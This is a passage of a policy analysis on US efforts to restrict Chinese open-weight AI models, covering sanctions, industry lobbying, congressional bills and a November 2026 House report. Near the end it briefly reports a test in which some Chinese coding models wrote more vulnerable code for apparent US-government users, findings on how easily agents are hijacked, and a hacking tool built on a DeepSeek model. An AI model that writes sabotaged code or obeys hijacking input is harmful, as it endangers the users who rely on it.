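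A government can also discourage companies from building on a model without banning it, because even an unfulfilled threat can be enough to deter them. One of Axios' sources called the real policy "slower and more durable", pointing to purchasing rules, the threat of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, predicted that officials would create "regulatory risk" around the models.

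The measures probably stalled for different reasons. A cloud ban or a hosting order would have raised costs for American start-ups and taken business from American cloud companies, so industry had good reason to fight it. An Entity List entry for DeepSeek would have cost American users very little, so fear of Beijing's reaction better explains that delay. According to Reuters' sources, the November disclosure plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

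### Sanctions and listings up to December

Within about four months of Bessent's threat, the administration had used both of the tools he named, but for other reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Target | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Five Chinese companies | Theft of Google's AI trade secrets |
| 19 November | Licence requirement for overseas computing | Data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries | Access to advanced American chips |
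| 23 November | Entity List entries | Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, Megaspeed and five other companies in South-East Asia | Risk of chip diversion |

The October sanctions came closest to carrying out the threat. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the United States had used the act only once before, and never against Chinese companies. But the sanctions were for the alleged theft of trade secrets, a much more familiar legal claim than distillation. Reuters still wrote in November that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies, so it apparently did not consider the five to be Chinese AI companies.

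China's Commerce Ministry responded a week later with draft rules that would let it punish foreign companies for stealing Chinese trade secrets. The rules would allow it to bar them from investing in China or trading with it, and to keep their staff out of the country. Kessler's worry about escalation was therefore reasonable, although it did not stop these sanctions.

The November additions to the Entity List included Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the major model developer that makes Qwen. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. The rule gave no specific violation by Apex, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba denies any violation.

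Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that the rule followed an American investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company, and a scandal in which Huang briefly lost his job at Nvidia. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, so the department had added no one during the dispute over K3. The entry limits Apex's purchases of American technology but doesn't prohibit downloading Qwen.

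In June the Pentagon had also named Alibaba and Baidu among companies it says support China's military. That designation had nothing to do with distillation or open weights either. Alibaba sued, and in late October a federal judge blocked some of the Pentagon's restrictions on the company.

The computing rule may affect Chinese open-weight models more than any of these listings, although it doesn't mention weights and falls outside the six degrees of restriction. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department wrote a new rule, which suggests that some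 of these rentals were lawful when Kratsios complained about Moonshot's servers in July.

Moonshot is especially exposed to a loss of overseas computing because it rents its computing and prefers overseas suppliers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if it lost all overseas access, the usual six months between its major releases could become twelve or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so the delay could be shorter. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu has instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, about a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5.

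## Who is pressing for limits and who is resisting

During the July 2026 dispute, none of the large American AI companies publicly asked the government to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter against restrictions, and Anthropic, which didn't sign, said it had never sought a ban. The companies disagreed mainly about whether the most capable models should have to be tested before publication. Those who wanted stricter limits were mostly officials, legislators and safety researchers, and they didn't all want the same rule.

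| Who | What they asked for or favoured | Degree | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No prohibition and no "premature restrictions" | None | Sells chips to whoever runs a model |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | The same | None | Rent out the machines on which customers run open-weight models, but sell closed models too |
| Meta | The same | None | Publishes open-weight models, and gains if rivals can't charge much for closed ones |
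| Little Tech Association (start-ups) | Targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models | Unspecified | Buy cheap models and build on them |
| OpenAI | A national framework for evaluating new models | Probably 1, but unspecified | Sells closed models, and wants few limits on its own releases |
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models | 1, or 5 if a failed test blocks release | Sells closed models |
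| China hawks | Chinese models out of agencies and, for some, out of business use | 2 to 4 | None obvious |
| Some safety researchers | An enforced delay between closed and open releases | 5 | None obvious |

### The industry letter and the start-ups

When Jensen Huang shared Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, it had 25 signatures, including those of Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google signed the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatures (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The copy Microsoft (2026) posted also lists Amazon and SpaceX.

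The signatories argued that open weights let a company choose a cheap model for an ordinary task, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They wrote that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". They conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They wanted the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, supply shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

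Each signatory can decide for itself when a restriction is no longer "premature," and the letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still support tests before release, or a rule keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies, which helps explain why so many competitors could agree on it.

The letter's signatories also called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a higher bar than NTIA's standard of significant evidence of risk. This is the weakest part of their case, because they had just acknowledged that a release is permanent.

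On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, sent letters to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models, The Next Web reported. Y Combinator, which funds young companies, and the privacy company Proton signed. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* calls the letters the wider start-up community's first coordinated effort on the issue.

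Their claim that a ban would cripple the next generation of companies is hard to check, and one popular statistic exaggerates how many depend on Chinese models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz writes in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that 80 percent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, gave the same percentage for start-ups seeking its money, then clarified that he meant 80 percent of the 20 to 30 percent that use open models. That is 16 to 24 percent of all applicants, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

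The share is smaller still among businesses in general. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending records from Ramp, a corporate-card company. In July, 6.1 percent of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI paid for a platform offering open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January. The figure leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines, and it does not show how many use a product such as Cursor's Composer 2 without knowing that it is built on an open-weight model. Still, a bar on business use would probably hurt a minority of companies badly and most others very little, and losses concentrated in this way tend to produce well-organised opposition.

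Researchers have a separate reason to resist limits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can take open-weight models apart. The Open Source Initiative was more moderate than the industry. Its *Openness Made All of This Possible* agreed that a "more mindful approach" to releasing models was sensible, but asked officials to consider what would be lost through restrictions.

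### Who has money at stake

Forlini doubted that any of the companies were speaking mainly from principle. OpenAI and Anthropic buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips but are trying to depend on them less, so companies that run open-weight models could become Nvidia's main customers. Huang therefore has reason to keep both groups happy. SiliconANGLE reported that he wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

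Venture investors have interests on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60 percent of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). If cheap models pull prices down, investors in those two companies lose and investors in companies that buy AI gain. Casado has invested in Cursor, whose maker built a product on Kimi.

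In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi (2026) complains that everyone involved keeps the discussion shallow to avoid exposing complexities that don't serve their goals. Since almost everyone has something to gain, motives are a poor guide to who is right, but they are more useful for predicting who will keep fighting. For example, a cloud company that earns money from Chinese models every month has a reason to stay involved after attention to the open letters fades.

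### Anthropic's call for mandatory tests

On 27 July, Anthropic published Amodei's answer to the letter. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build a stronger model than any American one and use it for war or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army, so barring American companies from using published models would not prevent this. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry those out.

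Amodei asked for stricter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

He did not say what should happen when a model fails. Requiring the developer only to publish the result would be degree 1, while barring release until the model passed would amount to a licence, which is degree 5. An open-weight model would also be more likely to fail than an equally capable closed one, because a careful tester would first remove the open-weight model's refusals. Anthropic can therefore truthfully oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category and still support a rule that would keep the most capable ones from being published.

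Amodei disagreed most sharply with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The argument is sound if a model can give that much help, but nobody has yet shown this in a laboratory with current open-weight models. Amodei wanted tests to settle the matter.

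Critics reply that tests would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The company would benefit, but it has also supported rules that would burden it. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with civil penalties. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) reports that the company was doubling its spending with a political committee that favours AI regulation. This suggests that Anthropic wants regulation generally, not just for rivals that release open-weight models.

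A stronger objection is that a testing requirement would be hard to enforce. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. Without that agreement, the US government could stop American websites and cloud providers from offering a Chinese model that had skipped the test. But that would mostly restrict legitimate businesses, and as Amodei had just explained, restricting them would not stop attackers.

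### OpenAI and the reports of private lobbying

The emphasis of OpenAI's public position changed within a week. On 22 July Axios described the company as united with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The company did not explain how the framework would treat published weights. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini and other journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and two days later OpenAI signed the letter.

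These statements are compatible, because the letter doesn't rule out evaluation. They also fit OpenAI's interests. It sells closed models, but the delay to GPT-5.6 also gave it reason to want fewer government limits on releases.

Press reports of private lobbying are more damaging but much harder to verify. Axios reported on 20 July that, according to a source close to the administration, leading laboratories "or their allies" had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. That would be roughly four to six approaches in the 18 months since Trump took office. Axios does not name the source, any laboratory or any official, and it cites no document. The "allies" could be investors or think tanks acting on their own.

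Sacks made a similar accusation under his own name, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". He seems to have based it on a public post by Dean Ball of OpenAI rather than on a private proposal. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay opposed to restrictions, claims more specifically that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences for developers and export controls on frontier models.

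An official who disliked licensing might well call such a proposal a ban, so Axios' source and Amodei could both be honestly describing the same conversations. If the source is right about how often the idea came up, the administration heard it several times without adopting it, so news that someone has pitched it again should barely raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a ban.

### Ball's argument about investment

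Ball posted his argument on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 (copied in full in onusoz, 2026). Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. OpenAI said he wasn't stating its official position.

In a follow-up, he argued that open-weight models spread existing abilities about as quickly as closed ones do but discourage investment in new abilities (cloudmagazin, 2026). A company spends billions on a training run because it expects customers to pay for the result. If a free model matches that result within months, customers can leave or demand lower prices, and investors become less willing to fund the next run.

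The lag determines how strong this effect is. If a developer can charge a premium only until an open-weight model catches up, and the lag shrinks from seven months to four, the developer has to earn 75 percent more each month to recover the same cost. Ball thought the state might eventually have to pay for AI as public infrastructure, an outcome he called "full AI communism". He wrote that while he worked in government, people had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away.

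Stout replies that Ball can't claim both that frontier models are valuable and that free ones will destroy the investment in them. But both claims can be true, because customers may pay well for a few months and then leave. Stout is more persuasive on Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of commercial ones. It became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, while companies made their money elsewhere. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* adds that investors paid for the internet's cables and data centres even though much of the software was free.

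In *Kimi K3*, published by Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepts Ball's point about investment but welcomes the result. He argues that lower profits at the closed laboratories would slow development of the most powerful systems and give society more time to prepare, while cheap models spread through the economy. If he and Ball are right about the economics, people who want AI to advance more slowly have a reason to favour open weights, even if they fear open models.

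Ball called "ban open source" one of the "dumber motifs" of the policy debate, although the argument is often taken as a case for a ban. He thought K3 made the world only a bit more dangerous. He expected agencies to publish warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, until regulated companies gave up Chinese models. He advised against frightening the large cloud companies, because start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". He later said he wasn't recommending that the government discourage Chinese AI. Such warnings fall below degree 1, but they could act as a de facto ban for a bank that fears its regulator.

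### China hawks and safety researchers

Officials and lawmakers who regard China as a strategic threat base their case on where a model comes from. They have wanted measures ranging from purchasing limits to blacklists and a ban on hosting. Besides citing theft and backdoors, they can argue that Chinese companies give models away to win foreign markets and weaken American competitors. Stout doubts this because a company that sells below cost normally plans to raise prices later, and a developer can't raise the price of a free file. Lambert's explanation is more compatible with their view. He thinks Chinese planners want distribution before profit, as they did with cars and solar panels, and the profit could come from later products.

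Amodei's point about the army is the best answer to hawks who fear Chinese military power. Lambert answers those who fear hacking by arguing that a ban would leave American companies with models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers abroad could use Chinese models to probe those companies' defences. Hawks who mainly fear dependence on China have a better case, since a rule about what American companies buy could reduce that dependence.

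Safety researchers are concerned with what a model can do, regardless of where it comes from. AI Frontiers reports that some have called for "nonproliferation" or for an enforced gap between closed and open releases. Under such a gap, no one could publish a model's weights until a closed model of similar ability had been out long enough for defenders to fix software.

At present, an American gap rule would reach few of the models it was meant for. Under a 180-day rule, going by Raschka's estimates from December 2026, Amazon would have had to hold back Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier, for only three days. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, would have had to wait almost three months, but the US government can't order Moonshot to wait. The rule would become useful if an American open-weight developer got close to the frontier, or if China adopted a similar rule.

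Lambert shares part of the researchers' concern. He thinks an open release of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm, but that it is much safer if the best models stay closed for several months before open-weight ones match them. He sees serious risks in openly releasing a model that no other model could match. He opposes heavy restrictions because he thinks open-weight models would eventually reach every dangerous capability anyway, and people who believed a law had solved the problem might stop preparing.

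In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a free publishing system, argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, he wrote that he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would. An American ban on a Chinese model would be hard to justify under the second condition, because people could still download the model from sites abroad.

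### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) links his departure to reports of two extramarital affairs, one allegedly with a suspected Chinese spy. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump called him a "National Treasure" and said the government had no evidence that he had broken the law.

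According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026), Nvidia said that senior American officials had given the board their views before it reinstated Huang, and that the company was confident his return posed no security risk. Huang therefore seems to have kept his access to the president, which mattered most in July. His position in Congress is weaker. Three House committee chairs have asked him and Nvidia's general counsel to sit for transcribed interviews in December, and investigations of the company continue. Lawmakers can now more easily dismiss his defence of Chinese models, fairly or not.

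Neither account links the affair to open-weight policy. The administration's November measures against Chinese companies concerned chips, and he was away for only eleven days. Nvidia may now have to use more of its influence to defend chip sales. Opposition to a ban would probably continue anyway, since Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the start-ups have their own reasons to oppose one.

### What a winning coalition would need

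China hawks can win limits on government purchases with almost no help from other groups. Federal agencies can usually find another supplier, and the industry letter contains no defense of Chinese models in federal systems. The DeepSeek order went no further than limiting government purchases.

To ban the hosting or business use of Chinese models, the hawks would have to divide the companies that stopped such a ban in July. They could exempt models already in use or give cloud companies a long time to replace them, but American substitutes would help more. Although Nvidia, Meta and Reflection signed the letter, they compete with Moonshot and Alibaba and would gain customers from a rule against Chinese models alone. They have less reason to want such a rule while their own models lag behind and their customers depend on Chinese ones.

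A licence for the most capable models would need different supporters. Safety researchers and Anthropic could agree on mandatory tests, and an exemption for small developers would give many start-ups less reason to object. Hawks would have to accept a rule that also covered Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI would have to decide that a restriction was no longer premature. A serious attack that investigators traced to an open-weight model could persuade both the hawks and OpenAI. Without such an attack, supporters would need a government test result alarming enough to persuade cloud companies to stop defending open-weight models, which earn them money.

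## Congress: bills and the November 2026 House report

Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from a ban on importing Chinese models to public support for American ones. None of the bills that would restrict open-weight models had passed by early December 2026. The most thorough congressional study, a House report published on 20 November, recommends bans in government systems and sensitive infrastructure but not a ban on publishing weights. The Department of Homeland Security had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies under a 2018 law.

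### A ban on importing Chinese models

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the broadest bill on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025).

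The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It defines technology to include any software or component supplied or deployed to make AI work, so the ban would almost certainly cover model weights.

The import ban doesn't define importing a model. An American who downloaded Kimi K2.5 from a server in China would fairly clearly have imported it. But most Americans get such models from Hugging Face, an American site. If Moonshot's upload to Hugging Face was the import, someone who later downloaded the file from an American server may not have imported it. The Commerce Department would have to settle this in regulations, which the bill requires within 90 days.

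The import ban also doesn't forbid owning or using a Chinese model. Companies could apparently keep whatever they downloaded before the deadline, and 180 days is long enough to copy every useful Chinese model. The ban would have more effect on later releases. The text also doesn't specify whether a retrained model such as Composer 2 would count as Chinese.

A wilful importer would face the criminal penalties in the export-control statute, which are up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine, according to DigiAlps' *20 years in jail or 1 million fine*. A separate part of the bill would forbid Americans to collaborate on AI research with a Chinese company or university. A company that did so could pay up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts.

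The bill would also prohibit exporting AI technology to China. Existing export rules generally exempt published material, but the bill's export ban does not. Anyone in China can download a model that Meta or Nvidia posts on a public site. If the Commerce Department treated such downloads as exports, American companies could no longer publish weights, and the bill would amount to a general prohibition (degree 6). Hawley didn't present it that way, and the department could write an exemption into its regulations. The import ban alone is closest to degree 4, although it would apply to private individuals as well as businesses.

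Hawley's bill had no cosponsors and no House companion when he introduced it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). In July 2026, the bill was in the Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan still listed Hawley as the only sponsor and no amendments.

### Testing as a condition of release

Hawley's second bill has a Democratic cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and applies to both American and Chinese models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

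The bill defines deployment as making a system available outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A developer would therefore have to join the programme before posting a model's weights.

The bill doesn't require the model to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated could apparently publish the weights even if the report was alarming. This makes it a duty to test (degree 1) rather than a licence. The bill doesn't define participation, so much of its effect would depend on how the department defined it. If a developer had to wait until testing was finished, a slow department could delay a release without refusing it.

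The daily fine would also be harder to stop for a model with open weights. A company that had released a closed model without testing could withdraw it to stop the fine from growing. If the company had published the weights, it couldn't undo the release, so it would have to join the programme late and hope the department considered the violation over.

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computing in the bill's threshold, so a capable model could fall below it. The bill would also do little about Chinese models. Its definition of a developer is broad enough to include Moonshot, but Washington would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing, and the bill puts no duty on Hugging Face or cloud companies as hosts.

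The programme could still lead to a licence. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended "licensing requirements". The department would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. A senator who thinks it is too early to require a licence could vote for this bill to gather evidence for one.

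The bill also comes close to what Anthropic and MacCarthy have asked for, since it makes testing mandatory and treats open and closed models alike. But it has moved slowly, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still showed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. Another tracking site, The Lobby News, had listed hearings in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, but the bill's text shows it was referred to Commerce.

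### Narrower bills

The No Adversarial AI Act would restrict only the government's own use of AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced it in June 2025. Under the bill, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews risks in government technology, would keep a public list of AI from adversary countries. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Moolenaar was still asking for a government-wide ban in November 2026.

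The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a joint project of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would require developers to report more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

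None of the reported changes concerns the publication of weights, but one could affect it indirectly. The rewritten bill would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California could revive something like SB 1047. A federal law that overrode all state AI rules would prevent that. For open-weight developers, whether states can pass stricter laws may matter more than the reporting duties.

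In September 2026 Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising those risks would not directly restrict anyone.

| Bill | What it would do | Degree | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) | Forbid importing Chinese AI technology and exporting American AI technology to China | About 4; 6 if posting weights counts as an export | Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2026 |
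| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Make government testing a condition of release above 10²⁶ operations | 1, with a plan that could lead to 5 | Senate Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep AI from adversary countries out of federal agencies | 2 | Introduced June 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require incident reports, disclosure and audits | 1 | Trahan rewriting it, November 2026 |
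| Open-source promotion bill | Promote American open models and warn about Chinese ones | None | Advancing, September 2026 |

### The ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies

The executive branch can already impose much of what the No Adversarial AI Act would require. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order on 24 July 2026 telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. He acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on a recommendation from the same council that would keep the list of adversary AI, ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) explains. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June.)

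The order doesn't cover national security systems, which come under the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department, the Navy and the states of New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

The order also bars products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's technology. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use within three business days of finding it.

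Mullin's reasons apply better to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. He objected that DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information from users and could pass their prompts to the Chinese government. An agency that ran the weights on its own server would send nothing to China. Mullin also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research he cited found flaws in the company's iPhone app. The order doesn't distinguish between the app and the weights, so an agency needs an exception even for a copy it runs itself.

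The government published the order on 20 October, 88 days after Mullin signed it. Until then, anyone relying on the public record to forecast restrictions on government use would have missed it.

If the council recommended similar orders against Moonshot or Alibaba, the secretary could issue them without a new law. A statute would be harder for a later administration to reverse than an order that the secretary reviews every year.

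### How the House committees investigated

Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Andrew Garbarino of New York, began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. They asked the companies why they chose Chinese models and what contact they had with the developers (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees wrote to DoorDash in July.

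The chairmen had already decided against a general ban by then. In a letter to DoorDash in the last week of July, quoted in a House Homeland Security Committee release, they acknowledged that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". The White House was debating far harsher measures against Moonshot at the time.

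Over seven months, the committees examined company documents and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and held private meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The committees had no power to question the Chinese developers. Their evidence about American users comes mainly from three companies, which the committees chose because they were known or suspected to use Chinese models, so it can't show how common such use is.

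### What the three companies were doing

Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support. Jones reported that its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" while open-weight ones offered "full flexibility". DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere's use of Kimi K2.5 was already public.

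The companies gave similar reasons, citing performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees reported a price gap of up to 30 times, which applies only to models that customers reach through a paid interface. As Uren points out, the committees didn't calculate what it costs a company to run a model on its own machines, so such a company could save more or less than the reported gap suggests.

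The committees also warned that the OpenRouter figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they leave out private copies. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American models for 36.5 percent, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. That lead is much narrower than OpenRouter's August figures suggest, though a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model.

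According to Yeni Şafak, the investigation did not establish that a Chinese model had caused a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the three companies. Uren finds the committees' account of the risk "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system could have hidden flaws. DoorDash said that it treats a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, expects most companies to be less careful. He said that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money up front (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

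Outside research gives the committees better support, at least on government use. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by Booz Allen, a large government contractor, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. The cause could be an association in the training data rather than sabotage, and the institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. An agency would be right to avoid such a model whatever the cause, but a food delivery company has less reason to worry about this particular result.

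The institute also cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model. Open weights therefore don't explain DeepSeek's weakness, and a buyer could avoid it by testing each model.

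### A real attack in South Korea

The foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Citing public reports, the chairmen write that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If that is right, supporters of restrictions can cite real victims as well as laboratory tests.

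The attacks are stronger evidence for a ban on publishing weights if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. If the attacker was paying for DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have closed the account, as it could with a closed model. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the model added to what the tool could already do. In either case, the committees' proposed limits on American agencies and infrastructure would not have stopped this attacker, because they are designed to protect organisations only from the models they use themselves.

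### The twelve recommendations

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. The table groups the main proposals by purpose and adds the degree of restriction that each involves.

| Purpose | What the committees ask for | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| American alternative | A national open-weight initiative with public computing, shared testing and government customers | None |
| Tracing | A standard for identifying a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product | 1 if compulsory |
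| Government use | No Chinese models in federal systems or contract work, and no federal cybersecurity grants to buy them | 2 |
| Critical infrastructure | Removal from sensitive functions | 2 and partly 4 |
| Threats and incidents | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a channel for sharing intelligence, and an independent board to investigate serious incidents | None |
| Distillation | Tougher action against unauthorised copying, and scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers | Depends on the penalty |
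| Allies | Common standards | None |

None of the recommendations in these accounts would prohibit developers from publishing weights or ordinary businesses from downloading them. But the tracing proposals may matter most for a later ban. Regulators can't easily tell which products contain a Chinese model. If companies had to keep a list of those products, a wider restriction would be much easier to enforce.

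The proposed American initiative would give developers "lawful access to American frontier models for training", which in practice would be authorised distillation. Uren likes the idea but expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to fight it, since the two companies would be helping to build cheaper competitors.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that might overcome this resistance. The closed laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. Congress could grant it to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models regularly, after an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be good enough to beat Chinese ones and still safe to publish. The programme could also make a ban on Chinese models easier to pass by supplying American substitutes.

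### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen argue that Chinese models are spreading the way Huawei and ZTE equipment did. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress barred federal agencies from buying it in 2018 and later had to pay for its removal. The chairmen conclude that it is better to act before a technology has spread.

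Even hardware has proved difficult to remove. In August 2026 a House investigation found that Chinese telecoms companies had kept footholds in American networks despite years of federal action (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

The comparison is misleading if it treats getting a government's own agencies and power companies to stop using a model as the same task as putting the model out of everyone's reach. A carrier that gives up Huawei has to buy new radios and send crews to install them, while a company that gives up Qwen has to choose another model, adapt it and test it again. The chairmen say this can take months. That is still much less work than rebuilding a network, so the $5 billion bill for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment is a poor guide to what a late ban on government use would cost.

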